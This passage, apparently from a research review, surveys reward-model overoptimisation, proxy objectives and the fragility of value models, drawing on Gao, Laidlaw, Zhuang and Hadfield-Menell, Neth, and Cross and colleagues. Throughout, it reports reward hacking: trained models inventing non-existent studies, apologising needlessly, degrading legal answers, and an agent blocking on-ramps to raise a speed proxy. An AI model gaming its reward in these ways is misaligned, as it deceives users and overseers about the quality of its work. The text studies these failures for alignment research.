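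*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) reports that reward models give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers, and that they inherit biases about values from the language models they are built on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A system trained against it can raise its score by apologising, even when no apology is needed.

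### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did better. With reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for all sizes, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also raised the gold score, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

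Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from tuning. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

Earlier researchers could not find a simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues have since tested one that follows from their theoretical limit on what M comparisons can achieve. They used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with up to 8,192 drafts. This peak rose almost linearly with √(ln M). On such a line, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 brings as much improvement as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

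### What a synthetic scorer leaves out

A gold scorer lets researchers measure the whole curve, but it is itself a reward model. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten drafts, the proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 drafts, it selected a description of a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it selected a statement about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

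The experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold scorer, but not the gap between people's judgements and what is good for them. If contractors can't see that an answer is false, a gold scorer trained on their judgements gives such answers high scores, and the measured curve can keep rising while true value falls. Gao and colleagues consider this missing source of overoptimisation the main limitation of their work. They also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

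Some measurements avoid a gold scorer by using questions with known answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model trained for legal reasoning. On 320 new examples, the training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into correct ones, a loss of 43 percentage points. The answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps, the average proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a loose limit on divergence would not have prevented this decline.

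On this task, the tuned model was clearly worse than the untuned one. Another reward could have produced a different result, so this doesn't show that legal training usually fails.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits systems trained directly on comparisons, as judged by another language model, GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes, and that evaluators that reason better are not necessarily more robust to optimisation.

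### Inconsistent raters and robust losses

Gao and colleagues used a gold scorer that is always consistent, unlike people. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and contractors err independently, that rate implies that each contractor gets about 16% of comparisons wrong.

Random mistakes on this scale are a smaller problem than they may seem. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and 34% of them differed from the gold scorer's ranking. The peak still rose roughly in line with √(ln M), although the fit was looser.

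Developers can also correct for random mistakes in the training loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation for labels that are wrong with a known probability ε. If L is the usual penalty for a label and L′ is the penalty for the opposite label, the corrected penalty is

((1 − ε) · L − ε · L′) / (1 − 2ε).

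Suppose ε, the share of wrong labels, is 20% and the model scores the better answer 1 point higher. The usual penalty is then 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one, while the corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. Averaged over 80% correct and 20% wrong labels, the corrected penalties come to 0.31, the same as the usual penalty when every label is correct. At ε = 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

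Another approach doesn't require knowing ε. Under the usual Bradley–Terry loss, a label has more influence on the model the more it contradicts the model's current scores. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the label's influence is 0.27 if the model already scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, and 0.99 if the model scores it 5 points lower. Wrong labels can therefore have more influence than correct ones. Under a *redescending* loss, a label's influence falls back towards zero when the label looks very implausible. Researchers have developed such a loss for preference data and used it to estimate which labels are wrong. Removing the suspected errors from one widely used dataset of human judgements improved the results of several training methods.

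Either correction can make things worse if the mistakes are systematic. If contractors usually overrate long answers, the correct labels look implausible, and a redescending loss gives them less weight. It could also discard the judgements of people who want something unusual.

Ratings can also shift because people change their standards. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined feedback from 50 people who rated agents as the agents learned game-like tasks. People may reward an agent for exploring early on, then penalise the same behaviour later because they expect it to reach the goal. Ji and Chen therefore compared ratings only within windows of about five seconds, and treated two ratings as equal if they differed by less than 5% of the scale. They also trained a separate reward model for each person and let these models vote. The voting version did better than training directly on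 ratings, and in the more complex tasks it also did better than an expert-designed reward. Voting suits tasks where people agree on the goal, such as finding a treasure, but not cases where they want different things, as members of a family might.

### Retraining and combining reward models

Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit of training in k rounds, each with fresh judgements and a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in the rounds add up to d, the final gold score is β · d · ln k higher than after a single round. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round has lost its entire gain at d = 7.4, while four rounds over the same distance would gain about 5. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The researchers did not test this calculation, and it must fail for very short rounds. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward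 Model beyond Semantics* adapts more continuously, using the internal states of the system in training to detect when that system has begun to exploit fixed patterns.

Developers can also average the scores of several reward models. In the best-of-100 example, averaging five models with independent errors would raise the gain from 1.25 to 1.98. But *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites findings that reward models make correlated errors when they share the same initial training. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models would raise the gain only to 1.50, and adding more models could not raise it above 1.59.

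### Penalties for moving too far

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty kept the system from moving past the peak but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask what kind of penalty can guarantee that tuning a system does not make it worse. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward (r > 0) for the behaviour of a starting system. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than that of the untuned starting system, which is the baseline by definition.

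Their theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. With each gain measured in standard deviations of the starting system's rewards,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average ratio of an action's probability after tuning to its probability before, taken over the tuned system's behaviour, minus 1. The theorem does not require the errors to follow a particular distribution or to be independent. The next table applies the theorem to best-of-n selection with normally distributed scores and r = 0.5.

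| Drafts | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if errors are normal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 2.27 | −0.08 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | −7.1 | 1.25 |

A developer who knows only the correlation can safely select from five drafts. With a hundred drafts, the formula no longer rules out a large loss, although the likely result under more favourable assumptions is a gain of 1.25. A better proxy lets the developer select from more drafts, and at r = 0.9 the guaranteed gain is still positive for 50.

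The theorem suggests penalising χ² instead of KL divergence, because χ² increases more when behaviour that was once very rare becomes more likely. If 1% of a system's answers have become 1,000 times more likely, they add about 0.07 to the KL divergence but about 10 to χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing the situations a system gets into, as well as its actions, with those of the starting system. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. A system that gave slightly less insulin each time acted much like the starting system, but the simulated patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are the same.

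The table shows the true reward in four of their tests. Higher numbers are better, and negative numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Starting system | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
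| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every system ended up worse than the one it started from. In the traffic simulation, the system raised average speed, the proxy, by blocking the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. With the χ² penalty, every system beat its starting point. The usual KL penalty made little difference to the pandemic result and left the insulin system slightly worse than before. For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the variation between repeated runs with the KL penalty.

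These results show each penalty at its best setting. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure true reward couldn't choose a strength this way. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires the correlation between the proxy and true reward. For the chatbot, true reward was again the score of a larger reward model. They did not train a chatbot directly on that score for comparison, because they found that with enough optimisation the system could exploit it too.

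## An objective that leaves something out

The family's assistant dropped the flood insurance and cut the music lessons because its objective included only the bills. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model such omissions and ask when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than at the start. That depends on how good the starting state was, how far the things left out can decline and how quickly people can correct the objective.

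### A website that optimises two things out of four

In the model, the world has L *features* that matter to people, and more of any feature is always better. The system's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L, and its score rises when any of those J features increases. Raising any feature uses some of a limited supply of resources, and lowering it frees some. Each feature also has a lower bound. The system changes the world gradually, by any route, until its score is as high as it can be.

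Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four features. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the features can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a true value of 20. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

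Suppose no feature can fall below 0, and the site starts with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. The table shows one possible path, where the two named features, revenue and engagement quality, rise together while diversity and well-being fall together.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | True value |
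|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| All spare resources in use | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gain used up | 6.7 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 18 |
| Score at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

On this route the system passes through the best possible state and keeps going because its score is still rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted a similar rise and fall in true value from their own starting point. True value eventually fell below its initial level, whichever two features the designers named.

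A site that starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 3 each for diversity and well-being has a true value of 8. The same system again brings true value to 14.1, now a gain of about 6. Even so, the designers would do better to stop the system early. If it used up the spare resources before it changed diversity or well-being, true value would reach 18.8 before falling to 14.1.

### Why unmentioned features fall

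Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 shows that if a system with any incomplete objective of this kind settles in a final state, every feature the objective leaves out is at its lower bound. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score, for example by removing a little of the remaining diversity and using the freed resources to increase revenue, so the score couldn't have been at its maximum.

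The argument depends on every feature competing for the same resources. Music lessons cost money, so an assistant that cuts bills can raise its score by cancelling them. It gains nothing by changing the children's bedtime, which doesn't affect the bills, but the model includes no features like that. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that the argument relies heavily on these assumptions and that the paper hardly discusses them.

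Where features do compete, the theorem helps explain why a proxy can stop tracking true value. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) points out that the proof doesn't require people to value the features in the objective. For example, a person who cares only about health might count steps, because people who walk more tend to be healthier. If extra steps eventually cut into sleep and recovery, maximising them breaks the correlation that made them a useful measure.

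In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that people with several tasks respond to pay in a related way, shifting effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies their model to AI systems. In this version, the system's behaviour depends partly on its evaluation and partly on true value, so an aspect of quality that the evaluation misses may suffer without falling to its minimum.

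Suppose accuracy and style matter equally, but the evaluation covers only style. Suppose also that the evaluation and true value have equal influence on the system. If the quality of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, a system with 10 units of effort spends 8 on style and 2 on accuracy. Total quality is 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an equal split. Wang and Huang prove that such a system always falls short of the best division of effort, though it may still be far better than no system.

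They also argue that evaluations miss more as systems gain tools. Each tool adds an aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 10 tools create 19 aspects and 100 tools create 1,090. An evaluator who can check only one aspect per tool would cover 53% of the aspects with 10 tools and 9% with 100.

An experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* shows what can happen to a feature that the objective leaves out. The researchers trained small language models against two reward models, neither of which checked facts. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and systems trained on it invented details about non-existent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. The other rewarded displays of diligence. One system trained on it learned to explain how to look answers up instead of giving them, and its share of correct answers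 to simple factual questions fell from 35% to 2%.

In the main experiments, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, which was the average of the scores from two larger reward models. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. Theorem 1 describes only where optimisation ends when no such penalty limits it.

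### How bad it can get

A feature at its lower bound is a disaster only if the bound is low. Theorem 2 covers the case where the bounds can be arbitrarily low. The website example can't illustrate this case, because squaring makes a diversity of −3 use as many resources as +3, so the system would gain nothing by going below 0.

In an example from Neth, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true value is x + y. A state costs 2^x + 2^y, and the budget is 20. The best state within the budget has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the system maximises happiness alone. In Neth's version beauty can't fall below 0, and the other rows of the table lower that limit.

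| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness when the system has finished | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Lowering beauty below 0 raises happiness by less than 0.08, no matter how far beauty falls. The system still lowers it, because its score counts the small gain in happiness but not the loss of beauty.

Theorem 2 depends on a condition called *compactness*. For any level of true value, the set of states that reach it and stay within the budget, ignoring the lower bounds, must be closed and must not extend forever in any direction. Moving the world ever further in one direction must therefore eventually exceed the budget or take true value below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under compactness, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes true value to any given level or lower, provided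 that some unmentioned feature can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that without compactness at least one incomplete objective can be optimised along some route without this happening.

Neth gives an example in which compactness fails and the omission does no harm. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the system maximises y alone. Each unit of x it gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the system reaches the best possible state even though its objective omits x.

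Such cases are unusual if people value each extra unit of a feature less as they get more of it, or if each extra unit uses more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two effects in a feature's *sensitivity*, the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. They assume that each feature contributes separately to value and to resource use, and that the resources used per unit never fall below some minimum. Under these assumptions, they prove that compactness holds if sensitivity never rises as a feature grows and eventually approaches zero. On the website, for example, a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so an extra unit of resources does twice as much good for a feature at 3 as for one at 6.

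These results concern objectives that leave features out. Cross and colleagues show that an objective can also lead to very bad outcomes if it includes every feature but weights them wrongly.

### Whether the present state is worth protecting

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when optimising a proxy does harm.

Compactness is too weak a condition to establish that anything gets worse. In the happiness example, it holds wherever people start. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if they start with 3 of each feature, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they start with 2 of each, so in the second case optimising happiness alone is slightly better than doing nothing. The lower bound on beauty protects them, and Theorem 2 shows only that people would end up worse off if the bound were low enough.

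Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any limit to how bad things can get. If true value can never fall below some worst level, then every feasible state has at least that value, and the set of feasible states isn't compact because it extends downwards forever once the lower bounds are ignored. Neth replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. Compactness no longer holds, but someone who starts with 3 of each still loses by maximising happiness, with true value falling from 0.998 to 0.986.

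He proposes two other conditions.

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state with the highest possible true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Minimal Balance and Theorem 1 together imply that optimising a proxy won't produce the best possible world. It may still improve the present one, as it does for people who start with 2 of each feature. Actual Balance implies that optimisation leaves people worse off than when they started. In Neth's example, a university department measures research success by number of publications. Publishing more papers of slightly lower significance might be an improvement. But if no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing all significance,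 Actual Balance holds, and a department that maximises its count will end up worse off.

Actual Balance also separates the two starting points of the website. Without any diversity, the site can be worth at most about 17.3. That is less than 18, so the site that starts at 18 should expect to lose value, but it is far more than 8, so the condition does not hold for the other start. The condition can miss some harmful cases. A site that starts with 4 of each feature has a true value of 16 and also ends at 14.1, but it does not meet the condition because a site with no diversity could be worth more than 16.

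Both conditions require less precise knowledge of true value than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best. Neth doesn't prove that the world meets either condition, but he argues for Actual Balance on the grounds that the present state usually contains some of everything that matters, often for good reasons.

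He also defines two measures of the loss from following a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best possible state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to, which is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.4 in the happiness example. If people could discover and maximise true value while losing less than 2.4 in the process, they should do so. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the present state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to. It is 1.75 for people who start with 3 of each feature, and −0.25 for those who start with 2 of each.

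Both papers describe only the end result of optimisation, so a department cannot use them to work out how many years of counting publications will do good before the harm begins.

### Leaving everything else as it is

In one of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the system keeps every unmentioned feature at its current level. If the objective also gives the named features the same weight people do, any gain in the system's score is an equal gain in true value (their Proposition 2).

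On the website, diversity and well-being would stay at 6, and the system could raise revenue and engagement quality only from 3 to 3.7 each, so true value would rise from 18 to 19.5. For the site whose true value started at 8, it would rise to 18.8, far above the 14.1 that unrestricted optimisation leads to.

It is hard to keep features constant when nobody has listed them. Researchers have tried to approximate this by limiting a system's overall effect on the world, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably. Keeping these features constant may not even be desirable. Another reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height the objective doesn't mention. The system would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The remedy therefore suits a world in which nothing changes unless the system changes it.

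### Changing the objective as the world changes

The other remedy is to let people revise the objective. At regular intervals, a person sees the current state and can keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off. Each new objective can still include only J features.

A rising score isn't enough by itself, because a system could raise its score by adding 0.01 to revenue while destroying 100 units of diversity. By Proposition 3, if people must prepare for the worst possible system, the best they can do is switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero.

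Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it changes nothing more than its score requires. An efficient system can still reduce diversity, but only to free resources for the features in its objective. Under Theorem 3, people should build the objective from the J features with the highest sensitivity at that moment and give them the same weights they have in true value. Within some distance of the current state, any increase in the system's score will then also increase true value.

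Moving resources can help because each unit does more good where it goes than where it came from. If revenue is at 4 and diversity is at 5.8, moving a small amount of resources from diversity to revenue gains 0.125 per unit and loses 0.086. As revenue rises and diversity falls, the gain per unit shrinks and the loss grows, and once revenue passes 5 the loss is larger. For small changes, the initial advantage outweighs this effect. The theorem also requires a clear gap in sensitivity between the features people name and the next most sensitive one.

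Proposition 4 uses Theorem 3 to limit how fast a system can move for a given time between reviews. The farthest it can move between two reviews is its maximum speed multiplied by the time between them. If that distance always stays within the range where Theorem 3 applies, true value rises in every interval in which the score does. To keep this guarantee, a system that moves twice as fast needs reviews twice as often.

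The next table shows what happens to the website that starts at 18 if its designers include revenue and engagement quality in the objective and then wait. Both included features rise at the same steady rate, and diversity and well-being fall equally once the spare resources run out.

| Time until the first review | True value if each named feature rises by 0.5 a week | True value if each named feature rises by 1 a week |
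|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 19.7 | 20 |
| 4 weeks | 20 | 16 |
| 8 weeks | 16 | 14.1 |

At a review after four weeks, the slower system has the site in its best possible state, while the faster system has made it worse than it was at the start. A summary of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on alignment research, adds that the frequency of updates matters even if people can reverse every change. The designers could restore the lost diversity later, but the site would have been worse in the meantime.

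*Rent-Seeking Language Models* offers some practical evidence for frequent correction. The researchers audited a random share of answers by replacing the reward model's score with a more reliable one and subtracting a fine if the original score had been much too high. They varied how often they audited but kept the average fine the same, so rarer audits carried larger fines. Auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the trained system's win rate in comparisons by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. However, more frequent audits also gave the system more of the reliable scores, which may explain part of the benefit. The fines changed the rewards for individual answers, so the experiment didn't test the choice of new features that Theorem 3 requires.

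### Reaching the best state

Repeated updates can stall before true value reaches its maximum. Suppose the website has 4 each of revenue, engagement quality and diversity, and 7.2 of well-being, for a total of 19.2. The designers can name two features, but three are equally sensitive. If they name revenue and engagement quality, the system might take resources from diversity, which matters just as much, and true value wouldn't rise. Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee improvement in this state, although true value could still rise by 0.8.

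The method in Proposition 5 avoids the problem by combining both remedies. At each review, people name the most and least sensitive features, and the system keeps all the others constant. The system can then move resources only from the feature where they do the least good to the one where they do the most.

On the website, the designers would first name revenue, at 4, and well-being, at 7.2. The system raises its score by bringing both to 5.8, which makes the total 19.7. Next they name diversity, still at 4, and well-being, and the system brings both to 5, for a total of 19.8. Naming engagement quality and revenue then brings all four features to 5 and the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always approaches the best possible state, as long as compactness holds and extra units of a feature don't become more valuable or take fewer resources to produce as the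 feature grows. They acknowledge that the procedure combines the practical difficulties of both remedies.

### Knowing what matters most now

Theorem 3 and the propositions that build on it rely on strong assumptions about the person in charge, who must see the current state, including features the objective doesn't name, and know which features are most sensitive. The model also assumes that the system lets the person change its objective.

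The reviewer who raised the growing tree objected that calculating sensitivities requires knowing both true value and how features compete for resources, and that anyone who knew true value could give it to the system as its objective. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, yet this remedy requires them to measure each feature in turn.

The objection is strongest if people need to know exact sensitivities. They can often tell what has become scarce without being able to describe everything they value. A parent who has just lost the music lessons knows that they matter more than another €20 of savings, even if the parent would never have thought to list them in January. Theorem 3 requires only the right J features and their relative weights near the current state, not a full account of true value. But people tend to notice what they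 value after losing it, and the theorem requires this information before the damage is done.

The reviewer also disputed that the paper shows interaction is necessary. The paper shows that interaction can be sufficient under strong assumptions. In the paper's model, a system that could hold all unmentioned features constant would improve on the starting state without further instructions.

### Stopping when things get worse

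Neth's own advice, which he calls "chill optimization", requires people to know less. They build the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it and watch whether life is getting better or worse overall. When true value starts to fall, they stop the system, look for a better proxy and start again.

For the website that starts at 18, true value rises to 20 and then falls. If the designers stop the system before true value falls back to 18, the site is still better than when they began, even if they miss the exact peak. They can do this without knowing that the decline comes from lost diversity.

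This strategy guarantees less than the procedure in Proposition 5. It may never reach the best possible state or even improve on the starting state. If the website had used its whole budget to begin with 6.4 each of revenue and engagement quality and 3 each of diversity and well-being, maximising the first two would have lowered true value from the first day. The designers could then only have limited the loss.

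People must also be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, which Neth considers difficult for several reasons. Some effects appear only after a delay, a common problem in control loops. If the site's users become unhappier, the cause could be the ranking, a rival's campaign or a natural disaster. Optimizing a proxy might even be doing some good while something else makes things worse, in which case stopping would be a mistake. An institution may also have legal reasons to keep using a measure that no longer works.

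Using several proxies at once can help because a system that must do well on all of them has fewer features left to sacrifice, but it can still sacrifice any feature that none of them measures.

Designers can also limit what the system can do, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a decline in time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. However, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, there is some proxy that improves on present performance even with very little information. Designers would still have to find that proxy and choose the right limit.

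## Value models that are almost right

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that a mind could share almost all human values and still create a future worth almost nothing. One mind he imagines lacks only boredom, so it works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another cares about pleasant feelings but not about what they refer to, so it enjoys the feeling of making discoveries without discovering anything. Yudkowsky claims that several different small errors would be this bad, not that every one would.

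An early reply, *On the fragility of values*, argued that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, and that the fragility lies in defining them. Neither essay specifies how small an error has to be before it stops mattering. Cross and colleagues try to answer that question with a formal model in which researchers test an agent's value model against human values and release the agent if it passes.

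### When a value model counts as catastrophic

Let f be the true value of each state of the world and g the agent's value model. Cross and colleagues model optimisation pressure with an *optimizer* that shifts probability towards states that score well under g, more strongly as its power k grows. One example is the *Boltzmann optimizer*, which multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k × g) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

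The function g is called *catastrophic* if unlimited optimization power lowers expected true value to the minimum across all states. This must hold for every optimizer and every starting distribution that gives each state a nonzero probability. A milder version requires only that expected true value end at or below a chosen level η.

### One wrong entry in a table

In the first example, two trains approach a railway junction where an agent sets two switches. The agent values everything the way the humans do, except a crash.

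| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely at the start, the Boltzmann optimizer gives these results.

| Power | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent had the correct values |
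|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |

The baseline, setting the switches at random, is worth 0.50. The agent with one wrong value does worse than that at every level of power above 0, even though it ranks the other three outcomes correctly.

Cross and colleagues suppose that, in a world with finitely many states, the researchers can limit the share of states on which f and g differ. If people consider no state perfect (worth 1), a catastrophic value model can pass any test that allows even one wrong state. With two switches there are four states, so one wrong state is an error rate of 25%. With twenty switches there are about a million states, so the researchers would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

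The threshold is higher if people consider some states perfect. Suppose both trains going straight were worth 1. An agent that also valued the crash at 1 would be indifferent between the two, and the Boltzmann optimizer would choose each half the time. This would be very bad, but it isn't catastrophic by the definition, because another optimizer could settle on the safe setting. To guarantee the crash, the agent must also undervalue going straight. In general, if people assign at least three different values, a catastrophic model must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one more.

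### A spike too thin to find

The result is worse for quantities that vary continuously, as most real ones do. Cross and colleagues describe the world with n numbers between 0 and 1, and require f and g to be continuous and to reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The researchers sample states to confirm that the probability of f and g differing by more than a tolerance α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic value model passes this test.

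The proof constructs such a model by copying f almost exactly and adding a narrow spike at the state people consider worst, so that the agent considers this state the best. The spike can be as thin as needed to keep the error rate below β.

Suppose the world is a single number x, and its true value is x. A proxy passes the test if it differs from the true value by more than 0.1 in fewer than one state in a thousand. It can pass by following x except for slight flattening at both ends, an upward spike of width 0.0003 at x = 0, and a similar downward spike elsewhere that brings the proxy to 0. If the researchers test 1,000 random states, they have at least a 40% chance of missing both spikes. In a world described by ten numbers, a spike could extend a tenth of the way across in every direction from its center and still take up only about one four-billionth of the space.

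The failure can also be sudden. With all states equally likely at the start, the Boltzmann optimizer raises true value in the one-number example from 0.50 to 0.96 at power 100. True value then falls to 0.60 at power 200 and 0.01 at power 300. Someone who watched the system improve up to power 100 would have little reason to expect the drop.

A limit on the largest error would rule this out. If g never differs from f by more than ε in any state, then the state with the highest score is worth at most 2ε less than the best one. With ε = 0.05, the agent in the example could lose at most 0.1. Fully specified values are robust in this sense. But sampling can't establish such a limit, because it doesn't measure the error in states nobody sampled. Deliberately checking the worst state doesn't help much either. Cross and colleagues note that a proxy could be correct in that state and still bring true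 value arbitrarily close to 0.

### Correct features, wrong trade-offs

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about every feature people care about and always wants more of each, but trades them off differently from how people do. They call its value model a *tradeoff proxy*.

Such an agent ends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no feature can increase without another decreasing, but it could end anywhere on it. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible feature levels are bounded, some tradeoff proxy brings true value down to η or below if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

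Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Using invented numbers, suppose neither quantity can fall below 0, their squares can add up to at most 100, and true value is their sum. The best state has about 7.1 of each and is worth 14.1. An agent that gives meals three times the weight of satisfaction ends with 9.5 units of meals and 3.2 of satisfaction, worth 12.6. Under the worst tradeoff proxy, the agent serves 10 units of meals and customers get no satisfaction, which is worth 10.

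Whether this is a disaster depends on where the restaurant started. If it began with 4 of each, worth 8, even the worst tradeoff proxy would improve it. If it began with 6 of each, worth 12, the agent that overweights meals would still improve it slightly, but the worst proxy would make it worse. A tradeoff proxy could reach the worst possible state only if that state were on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

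### Possible and likely

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show training is likely to produce them. They describe the spike in their proof as not particularly natural. Among value models that pass a strict test, they expect the most natural ones to be well aligned.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose a junction has a million settings, the best of them worth 0.9, and each error replaces a setting's value with a random number between 0 and 1. With a single error, the agent prefers the worst setting only if the error falls on that setting and exceeds 0.9, a one in ten million chance. With a thousand errors, which is still only 0.1% of settings, one of the affected settings almost certainly has the highest score, so the agent in effect chooses a setting at random. That would waste everything the agent had learned, but a random setting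 is rarely the worst one.

To estimate how likely a catastrophe is, researchers would need to know the probability that training produces each value model. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from evidence that trained networks favour simple functions. They add that researchers could then give any particular function almost any probability by changing the programming language they use to measure simplicity.

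Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that bad outcomes are the plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because the network can represent only some functions, the data are finite and the search for a good solution stops early. The objective also falls short of what its developers want.

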